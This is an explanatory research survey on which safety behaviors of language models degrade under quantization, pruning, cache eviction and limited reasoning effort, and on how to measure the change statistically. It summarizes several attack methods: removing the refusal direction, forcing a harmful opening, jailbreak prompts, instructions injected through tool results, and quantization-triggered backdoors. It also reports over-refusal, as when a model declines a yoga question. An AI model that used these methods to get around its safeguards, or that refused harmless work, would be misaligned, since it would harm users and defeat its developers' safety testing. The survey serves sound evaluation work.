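# Which Safety Behaviors Degrade First When AI Models Run Under Computational Stress

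## The stresses on a running model and the behaviors at risk

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge and habits are stored in billions of learned numbers called weights. Before release, developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth, and follows its operator's instructions over those it finds on a web page. The public then often uses a cheaper or busier copy of the model. A model is under computational stress when it has less precise weights, fewer weights, less usable memory for the conversation or less computation than it had in its safety tests, or when its input is much longer. The practical question is which of the tested behaviors degrades first, and whether a tester can predict it.

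### Why the served model differs from the tested one

Much of the pressure comes from limited memory. Singh (2026) points out in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that Meta's Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, while one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, holds 80 GB. Smaller models have the same problem on smaller machines. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports that 4-bit storage cuts the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from about 16 GiB to 5.7 GiB, which lets the model fit on an ordinary graphics card.

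Smaller weights also speed up text generation. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight. By Singh's arithmetic, it performs about one operation per byte it reads, when an H100 could perform about 295. Nearly all its time goes to reading memory, so it runs faster when there are fewer bytes to read. Operators also save money by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once to write a token for each of them. Assuming an H100 costs $4 an hour, Verma (2026) calculated in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a million output tokens cost $7.96 with one request at a time and about six cents with the chip kept full. But each extra user's conversation takes up memory, which brings the operator back to the first problem.

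On phones and laptops, 4-bit copies are the norm. Kaya (2026) says in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that third parties often make these copies with a single command and check only that they are still capable. Even an uncompressed model can behave differently on different servers. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who kept the weights, prompts and precision fixed and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) changed by 8.9 percentage points. A safety score therefore depends on how the model was run as well as on the model itself.

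### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits, for example, can represent sixteen whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. With a step of 0.10, the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 become 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model reads them back as 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. If all four inputs equal 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.55 to 0.50.

If a fifth weight of 7.0 shares the same step, the step has to grow to 1.0 to reach it, and −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 all round to zero. Most formats therefore give each small block of weights its own step. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation: if the largest weight in a block has size *a*, then *b* bits give a step of about 2*a*/(2^*b* − 1), and the variance of the error is the step squared, divided by 12. Each bit removed roughly quadruples that variance. A 4-bit step is 17 times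 as wide as an 8-bit one, so an 8-bit copy can serve as a nearly lossless reference for testing a 4-bit copy.

Four names recur in the literature:

- Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest available value and takes nothing else into account.
- GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer with some sample text and picks rounded weights Ŵ that keep each layer's output close to the original, by minimizing ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X is the layer's input.
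- AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses sample text to find the channels of weights that matter most to the output, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF k-quants are formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. They divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups with their own steps, and some variants spend more bits on some parts than on others.

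Two builds, or compressed copies of a model, can differ even when their labels show the same bit count. Kurt puts the k-quant Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, while Kaya's Q4_K_M files came to 5.00. Kaya's round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ builds all used exactly 4.50 bits per weight but contained different rounded values.

Pruning deletes weights. The simplest rule removes the half closest to zero, so of the four weights above it keeps 0.70 and −0.31 and sets the others to zero. The sum drops from 0.55 to 0.39, a bigger error than rounding made. Applying the rule to a whole matrix sets half its entries to zero, but scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware, which still processes every entry. Some methods therefore set two of every four weights to zero, a regular pattern that certain Nvidia chips can use to save time. Others remove whole attention heads or layers.

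### The memory of a conversation

To choose its next token, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) looks back at the earlier ones. For each of them it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it need not compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Singh gives its size in bytes as

B = 2 × L × n × d × s × w

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads per layer, d the numbers per head, s the length of the conversation in tokens and w the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values both need storing. For Llama-3-70B this makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for every token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, and one of a million needs 328 GB, more than four H100s can hold. Newer designs need less. In Qwen3.6-27B only 16 of the 64 layers keep a full cache, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts the total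 at 8 GiB for 128K tokens, but the cache still grows in proportion to length.

Long conversations therefore crowd out other users. Verma found that an H100 running Qwen3-14B had cache room for 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768. To fit more, an operator can quantize the cache, which introduces the same kind of rounding error as before, or evict entries from it. One eviction method keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones; another keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. Singh warns that eviction is irreversible, and that tasks which depend on arbitrary earlier positions fail abruptly once too little of the cache is left. A safety rule can be in one of those positions. If the operator's opening instructions say never to give out customers' addresses, and the cache evicts those entries, the model can no longer access the rule.

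The context window is a separate limit: the most text a model can take into account at once, its own reply included. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts it at a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for older ones. Instructions, tool descriptions, documents and the model's hidden reasoning all count toward it. What happens when it fills depends on the software:

- If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface for developers returns an error.
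- If the reply reaches the limit, recent models stop in the middle of it.
- A chat application may drop the oldest messages first.
- Under compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, a summary replaces the older turns. Developers can write their own summarization prompt in case the default summary leaves out something a later turn needs.

A window need not be full to cause trouble. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows.

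### The effort setting

Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max," but not every model accepts all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none." Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as only soft guidance. The company adds that its models tend to think less per request as a conversation grows, so reasoning can decrease in a long chat without anyone choosing to reduce it.

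A cap on output tokens is a hard limit on thinking and answer combined, so a model can use up the whole allowance on thinking and return nothing visible. OpenAI therefore suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. When Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with thinking switched on, the average answer was zero tokens long and accuracy on school math problems was 8.4%. In a safety test, an empty reply to a harmful request is harmless but isn't a refusal, so it needs its own scoring category.

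### The behaviors and how testers score them

**Refusal.** The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. AdvBench, a 2023 list of about 500 short harmful instructions, is a common source of prompts. The simplest way to score replies is to search for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. It also uses a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the content is unsafe, because phrase matching cannot tell whether a reply is coherent or harmful. This limitation matters more under stress, since a badly damaged model may produce gibberish, which phrase matching counts as compliance.

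AgentHarm extends the idea to agents, models that act through tools such as email or a browser. It gives them malicious multi-step tasks and measures both how often they refuse and how much of each task they complete. A compressed model may fail at the steps without being any more likely to refuse, so a lower completion score alone is poor evidence of safety.

**Over-refusal.** A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so XSTest measures the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. Its 250 prompts resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The share is rarely zero even before a model is stressed. Kaya's three small models fully or partly refused 26.0%, 17.2% and 17.6% of the prompts before any compression.

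**Honesty** refers to three separate measurements here. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. In the version Kurt used, the score is the share of probability a model assigns to the true answers from a fixed list; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 54.79 out of 100 at 16 bits. That version doesn't evaluate written replies, so a model can score well on it and still give false answers in conversation. Abstention tests measure how often a model responds that it cannot answer a question when it can't. Sycophancy tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. A model could degrade on one of these measures and not on another, and an average of the three would hide which one changed.

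**Instruction hierarchy.** A developer's instruction (usually in the system prompt, the operator's text placed before the conversation) should outrank a user's, and a user's should outrank anything in a document or tool result. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests which instruction a model follows when two conflict, using 2,323 conflicts and 365 controls without a conflict. In one conflict, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples." In others, a tool returns text with an instruction hidden in it. Each test is pass or fail. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with a user's, but only 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with one in a tool result. The controls are especially important for stressed models, because a model that can no longer follow a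 formatting rule at all will also fail the conflict tests, for reasons unrelated to rank.

**Social bias.** In BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a model reads about a situation involving, for example, an old man and a young man, and must answer which of them struggled with a phone. When the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown." The bias score for these cases is (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown" − 1). It is zero when the errors fall evenly on both sides and positive when they follow the stereotype. Accuracy alone would not show whether a model had become more prejudiced or was just making more careless errors.

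For all of these, later sections compare the original and stressed models on the same prompts. The shift is the net change in the rate, the churn is the share of individual outcomes that change, and the onset is the mildest stress at which the shift passes a preset threshold.

### Why people expected refusal to break first

Two papers from 2024 shaped expectations. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot," that share fell to 2.1%. The base model had picked up this pattern from ordinary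 writing, where text that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

When Qi and colleagues filled in the first tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time. They called this vulnerability shallow safety alignment.

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction, r. Removing this direction from every layer (x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is r scaled to length one) largely stopped 13 open chat models, the biggest with 72 billion weights, from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because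 yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights can make the removal permanent, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

It was reasonable to conclude that refusal would be fragile, because whether a model refused seemed to depend on a few opening words, and those words on one direction in the activations. Compression disturbs all the activations a little. An error in the middle of a long answer may do limited damage, but where the model only narrowly preferred "I cannot" to "Sure" (a small decision margin), a small disturbance could change the whole reply.

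Later work has weakened both premises. Shallowness depends on the training method. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Models' activations also still distinguish harmful from harmless text after the models have stopped refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open a model's turn deep inside a harmful reply, and the activations there separated the two kinds of text more clearly the further the reply had gone.

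The single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025, one that found families of directions able to control refusal, and one that found a model's recognition of harm to be separate from its decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A single direction therefore still describes the effect of pushing fairly well, though not how the model stores its reasons for refusing.

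Kaya tested whether movement along the refusal direction explains how compression changes a model's behavior. Rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits moved its activations away from refusal and made it more likely to continue a harmful reply already started for it. But several other altered copies moved nearly as far without complying more, and across 15 altered copies the correlation between movement and behavior was weak (−0.44, p = 0.10). The correlation was slightly stronger in Llama-3.2-3B (−0.54, p = 0.047), but the copy whose behavior changed most had moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. Both models are small, and the relationship may be more consistent in larger ones, but so far measuring movement along the refusal direction cannot replace testing the compressed model's behavior.

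## Measuring a change in safety behavior against the noise

To test how stress changes a model's behavior, a tester runs the same prompts on three versions: the original, the stressed copy and a null build, which is a nearly lossless copy, usually at 8 bits. Some outcomes change even when nothing important in the model has, and without the null build the tester can't tell this ordinary noise from damage.

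Take 400 harmful prompts. Both the original and the stressed copy refuse some of them, and neither refuses some others. Suppose the original alone refuses 40 (call this number *b*) and the stressed copy alone refuses 36 (call it *c*). Then, with N prompts in all,

churn = (b + c) / N = 76 / 400 = 19%

shift = (c − b) / N = −4 / 400 = −1 point

Nearly a fifth of the outcomes changed, but the refusal rate barely moved because the changes went in both directions. Only the shift in the refusal rate shows whether the stressed copy refuses less overall. Churn, the share of outcomes that changed, matters to anyone who relies on a particular answer, and it determines how many prompts a test needs.

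The usual test for a shift, McNemar's test (1947), uses only the prompts on which the two copies differ. If the stress had no net effect, each changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic z = (b − c) / √(b + c) would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. Here z = 4 / √76 = 0.46, which is no evidence of a shift. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided form of the test that detects only losses. For refusal, a two-sided test is safer because a stressed model may also refuse more.

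When few outcomes change, testers often calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found this exact version too cautious and recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For 16 changes one way and 6 the other, the exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

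### How much changes when nothing important has

Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the chip, the engine or the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). If two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digits can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices of a small Qwen model, running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all near-ties. Running the texts alone a second time changed none.

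The effect is larger on whole benchmark answers. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions. Repeating the identical command switched 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong, and using a different engine, chip or number of chips switched 2.4% to 2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, separated the sources of noise for Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion weights that pick one answer from a fixed list. They used the same 2,400 decisions each time:

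| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0% |
| Restart of vLLM, another popular engine | 0–0.92% |
| Engine | 0.25–0.67% |
| Batch size | 0.33–0.62% |
| Kernel (the low-level routine that does the arithmetic) | 0.42–0.58% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit weights | 3.50–5.79% |

The 4-bit effects were clearly larger than any of the noise, and the 8-bit effects usually were too. On the smaller model, one 8-bit format, FP8, changed 51 decisions, while restarting the 16-bit original changed none, contrary to Blagojevich and Sunderland's prediction that FP8 would be no noisier than a restart.

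Their results also show that a single repeat could have understated the noise more than fivefold. When they started the 27B model's 4-bit vLLM build a third time, it differed from the second start on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. They advise running both copies on the same engine, restarting the compressed one more than once, and recording which kernel ran. On the full set of 31,275 questions, a different 4-bit build of the 27B model changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so its score fell by only six questions.

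*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how batching affects refusals. In three small models, automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety outcomes changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected changes and judged only 17 to be real. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change, and the corrected rate was about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automatic scoring put the rate between 0% and 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again with standard kernels, but none changed with kernels that give the same result regardless of the batch. Batching can therefore change refusals, but a tester with limited time should check quantization first, as Kadadekar also recommends.

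### Opposite shifts in two 4-bit models

Kaya compared originals, 8-bit null builds and 4-bit builds of three chat models, and registered the main tests before collecting the data for them. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. These tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed, so every build of a model continued the same words. In the free start, the model wrote its whole reply to jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Kaya used 200 of these prompts for exploration and held back 400 others for the final test. The models always generated the most likely next token and stopped after 128 tokens.

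The 8-bit builds showed why the null matters. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of their forced-start replies matched the original's exactly, and a judge (a larger model that labeled each reply) changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts. The rate of harmful replies hardly moved. In this table, a positive shift means more compliance, in percentage points:

| Model | 8-bit churn, forced | 8-bit shift, forced | 4-bit churn, forced | 4-bit shift, forced | 4-bit shift, free |
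|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

These churn figures are several times those for the Clef models, probably because one changed token can change the rest of a written reply. With random sampling, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and the original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%, so churn would have been almost useless there as a sign of damage.

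Two of the 4-bit shifts stand out from the noise. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of forced starts, up from 18.0% for the original. Only the 4-bit build did so on 68 prompts, and only the original did on 33 (z = 3.5). Measured by human labels, the shift was +19.4 points, although the 95% interval runs from +6.0 to +33.4. In the free start, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build did on 13 (z = 5.0). Compliance by Llama's 8-bit build fell by only 1.3 points on the same prompts.

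Both results depended on how the reply began. When Kaya made Llama-3.2-3B open with "Sure, here is" on those jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit shift shrank to a nonsignificant −1.3 points. A test that used only one kind of opening would have missed one of the two shifts.

On the 200 exploratory prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and was not significant after Kaya corrected for multiple tests. The most striking result from an exploratory run is usually partly due to luck, so it helps to retest it on fresh prompts.

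### Whether the size of the error or its pattern matters

A 4-bit build changes every weight slightly, so any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect. Kaya tested this by building copies with artificial errors. If rounding turns a weight of −0.31 into −0.30, the error is +0.01. The mirrored copy reverses the error's sign, making the weight −0.32. Scaled copies apply half or twice the error. Shuffled copies rearrange the errors among the 64 weights of a block, and Gaussian copies replace them with random noise of the same overall size.

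| Error in the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or Gaussian copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the shuffled and Gaussian copies hardly moved the models. If only the size of the error mattered, they should have moved each model in the same direction as real rounding did. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and enlarging the error increased the shift almost in proportion. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift came from the particular rounding error in that build.

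The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled copies shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, averaging about half the real shift, while its Gaussian copies shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift may not depend on the sign of the error. Neither mirrored result was significant on its own, although both differed clearly from the real build's. Six random copies per model is a small sample.

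A tester can infer little about one build from a result for another, which may be one reason audits of quantized models disagree. AWQ, at the same bits per weight, reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels.

A capability check won't reliably reveal the problem either. The half-error copy of Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original but complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often. The build in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, predicted text worse than any other sound build, but Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate stayed almost unchanged in that format.

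### How many prompts a test needs

The more outcomes change at random, the more prompts it takes to see a net change. By the power formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper, the number needed to detect a shift δ when a share *p* of the outcomes changes is roughly

N = p × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With 15% churn and a 5-point shift, N = 0.15 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05², or about 470 prompts.

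The McNemar calculation shows why this is enough. Of 470 outcomes, about 70.5 change. A 5-point loss of refusal is a net loss of 23.5, so about 47 prompts go from refusal to compliance and 23.5 go the other way. That gives

z = (47 − 23.5) / √70.5 = 2.80

By chance, z varies by about 1 in either direction from one set of prompts to another, so it exceeds 1.96 in about four tests out of five. The observed shift is significant if it is at least about 3.5 points.

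At the same churn, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 118 prompts, and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 2,940. Pairing makes these numbers much smaller. If the two copies had answered separate sets of prompts, with refusal rates near 50%, detecting a 5-point shift would take nearly 1,600 prompts for each copy.

Many safety tests are too small to support the claims based on them. At 15% churn, XSTest's 250 safe prompts can reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had a refusal rate 6.4 points lower on these prompts, with 15.2% churn, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculated that the smallest shift a set of 35 harmful requests could detect was 11 to 23 points.

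Adding paraphrases reduces uncertainty less than adding the same number of new questions would, because a model tends to answer all versions of a question alike. Kaplan therefore treats a question and its six paraphrases as one unit when calculating uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard error formulas that account for both pairing and clusters of related questions.

Another way to save effort is to drop prompts whose outcome never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and identified the benchmark questions it always got right or always got wrong. Removing them cut one test almost in half and kept 86% of the answers that a 4-bit build changed. This is riskier for safety tests, because the requests the original always refuses are the ones an operator most needs the stressed copy to refuse, so at least one full run should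 include them.

Kaplan (2026) stresses in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that a result that is not significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. To claim that two copies are equivalent, a tester chooses a tolerable difference in advance and checks that the whole 90% interval lies inside it. Kaya chose 5 points. By the judge's labels, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed in the forced start, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. By human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so the small estimated shift (+0.7) was little evidence that the copies were equivalent.

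Running many tests also produces false alarms. Six behaviors at five levels of stress make 30 tests, and at the 5% level one or two of them will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed. Kaya used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. One null build, an 8-bit llama.cpp copy of Llama-3.2-3B, complied 2.8 points less often than its original. That difference was significant before the correction (p = 0.027) but not after it (p = 0.11).

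### Judge errors and unfinished replies

The gap between +6.2 and +19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B came from how the replies were labeled, since both figures used the same replies. Kaya's judge marked 21.1% of the model's forced-start replies as harmful, while Kaya, the only human labeler, marked 38.3%. Much of the difference was in replies that were cut off at the 128-token limit, as 85% of the 4-bit build's were. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and had only begun to comply when they were cut off. The judge tended to require the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the unfinished replies and 12.9% of the finished ones.

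A tester can check whether the token limit caused a shift by raising the limit. On 150 prompts, tripling it changed Qwen2.5-3B's shift from +4.0 to +6.0 points and left Llama-3.2-3B's free-start shift at −10.7 points, so the limit does not seem to have caused either shift. But a stress can change the length of replies, so a tester should report the share of unfinished replies for each copy.

Simple algebra shows when judge errors matter. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *t* the share of harmless ones that it passes. The judge then reports

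θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

If *s* and *t* are the same for both copies, the reported shift is the true shift multiplied by s + t − 1. An imperfect judge makes the shift look smaller but doesn't reverse it. In the paper on disposition drift, Kaplan relies on this when arguing that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison.

The judge's errors don't cancel if the stress changes its accuracy. Suppose harmful replies rise from 30% to 35%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies from both copies. It flags 80% of the original's harmful replies but only 60% of the stressed copy's, because those are less coherent. The measured rate of harmful replies is then 27.5% for the original and about 24.3% for the stressed copy, so a 5-point rise in harm looks like a 3-point fall.

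Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on real answers. On biology questions, one judge's s + t − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A model and its 4-bit copy should usually be more alike than Qwen and Gemma are, but a badly damaged copy may not be.

Automatic safety judges have a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of them from jailbreak attacks. The judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and was often close to chance. The sample included only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the results measure false alarms much better than missed harm.

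The remedy is to have people label some replies from *both* copies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *s* and *t* from replies that both people and the judge have labeled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. The corrected rate is (reported rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1). Fiedler warns against using one model's values of *s* and *t* to correct another's rate, which in one case made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

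Kaya labeled every prompt on which the judge gave the two copies different verdicts, because those are the ones people usually need to check. Kaya also labeled 25 random pairs of replies from each group in which the verdicts agreed. These small samples make the interval wide. For Qwen2.5-3B, 25 pairs had to represent the 393 in which the judge found no harm in either reply.

### Why refusal and over-refusal belong together

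A drop in refusals can mean that a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it has become more willing to answer everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

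d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses d′ for the separation between harmful and harmless requests and *c* for the refusal threshold. At a lower threshold, the model refuses more requests of both kinds. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest. Both papers first add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts, because *z* is infinite at refusal rates of 0% and 100%.

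A hypothetical model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so its separation (d′) is 2.56 and its threshold (*c*) is zero. Under stress, one copy refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its separation is nearly the same, at 2.49, but its threshold has risen to 0.40, so it is more permissive. Another stressed copy also refuses 80% of harmful requests, but it refuses 20% of harmless ones. Its threshold is still zero, but its separation has dropped to 1.68. A stricter system prompt might make up for much of the first copy's loss, but it would make the second refuse even more harmless requests.

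Llama-3.2-3B is a real example of a moving threshold. Its 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but it also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. If every jailbreak prompt it did not fulfil counts as a refusal, Kaya's rates give a separation of about 1.4 both before and after compression, while the threshold falls from 0.59 to 0.32. The build refused more prompts in that style without getting better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Its refusal rate on plain safe requests from XSTest hardly changed, so XSTest alone would not have revealed the shift.

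### What it means for a behavior to fail first

Suppose a stress reduces refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 80%, and compliance with the instruction hierarchy from 40% to 30%. Refusal has lost more percentage points (15 against 10), but it retains 84% of its original level (80 ÷ 95), while hierarchy compliance retains only 75%. Which behavior degraded more depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or relative to the original level.

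Onset can give yet another answer, because it depends on what happened at milder levels. These invented figures end at the same rates:

| Weights | Refusal | Hierarchy compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 95% | 40% |
| 5-bit | 94% | 37% |
| 4-bit | 92% | 34% |
| 3-bit | 80% | 30% |

With a threshold of 5 points, hierarchy compliance fails first, at 4 bits, and refusal follows at 3 bits, but only refusal fails if the threshold is 12 points. Because the threshold affects which behavior fails first, testers have to set it before the test. It should also be well above the shift in the null build.

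The right measure depends on the decision. Onset suits an operator who wants the cheapest setting that is still acceptable. Points lost show the practical consequences directly. In the example, 15 more harmful requests in every hundred get through. Share retained allows for different starting levels, but it is unreliable when the starting level is low. A fall from 4% to 2% halves the rate of a behavior but may be only noise. Shares can also mislead if they describe only successes. In the example, failures to refuse quadrupled, from 5% to 20%, while hierarchy failures rose by a sixth, from 60% to 70%. Testers should therefore publish the rates before and after, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

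Testing behaviors with different numbers of prompts can create a false order of degradation. At 15% churn, 2,000 refusal prompts can detect a shift of about 2.4 points, while 250 hierarchy prompts can detect only shifts of nearly 7 points or more. If both behaviors decline together, refusal will appear to fail first because its test is more sensitive. To claim an order, the tester has to compare the two shifts directly and show that the interval for their difference excludes zero. Finding that one shift is significant and the other is not isn't enough.

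## Testing models with lower-precision weights

A test of a quantized model should use the exact file that people will run. Builds with the same bit count can behave differently, so the tester should record the format, how many weights share a step size, which sample text guided the rounding, and which engine ran the model. The tester should also note whether the build rounds activations as well as weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* examined seven ways of approximating activations, including quantization, and found that they consistently made models less safe.

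The file's origin matters too. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it, so tests of the full-precision version can't reveal the problem.

A quick check on ordinary text will catch a build that is simply broken. Kaya measured how much worse each build predicted the original's harmless replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, the error per token rose by 0.14 in the default 4-bit build and by 9.3 in a GPTQ build, which Kaya discarded. A build that passes this check still needs safety tests. The original, an 8-bit null build and the quantized build should all run in the same engine with the same chat template (the markers that show a model where each turn begins). The prompts should include:

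- plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, with harmless requests in both styles
- questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, mixed with questions that it does
- factual questions, some followed by a user's mistaken objection
- conflicts between instructions of different rank, with controls that contain no conflict

Published tests of quantized models mostly cover refusal and bias. The most detailed tests described here did not cover sycophancy or the instruction hierarchy, so a tester has to measure those from scratch.

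### Refusal across 51 builds

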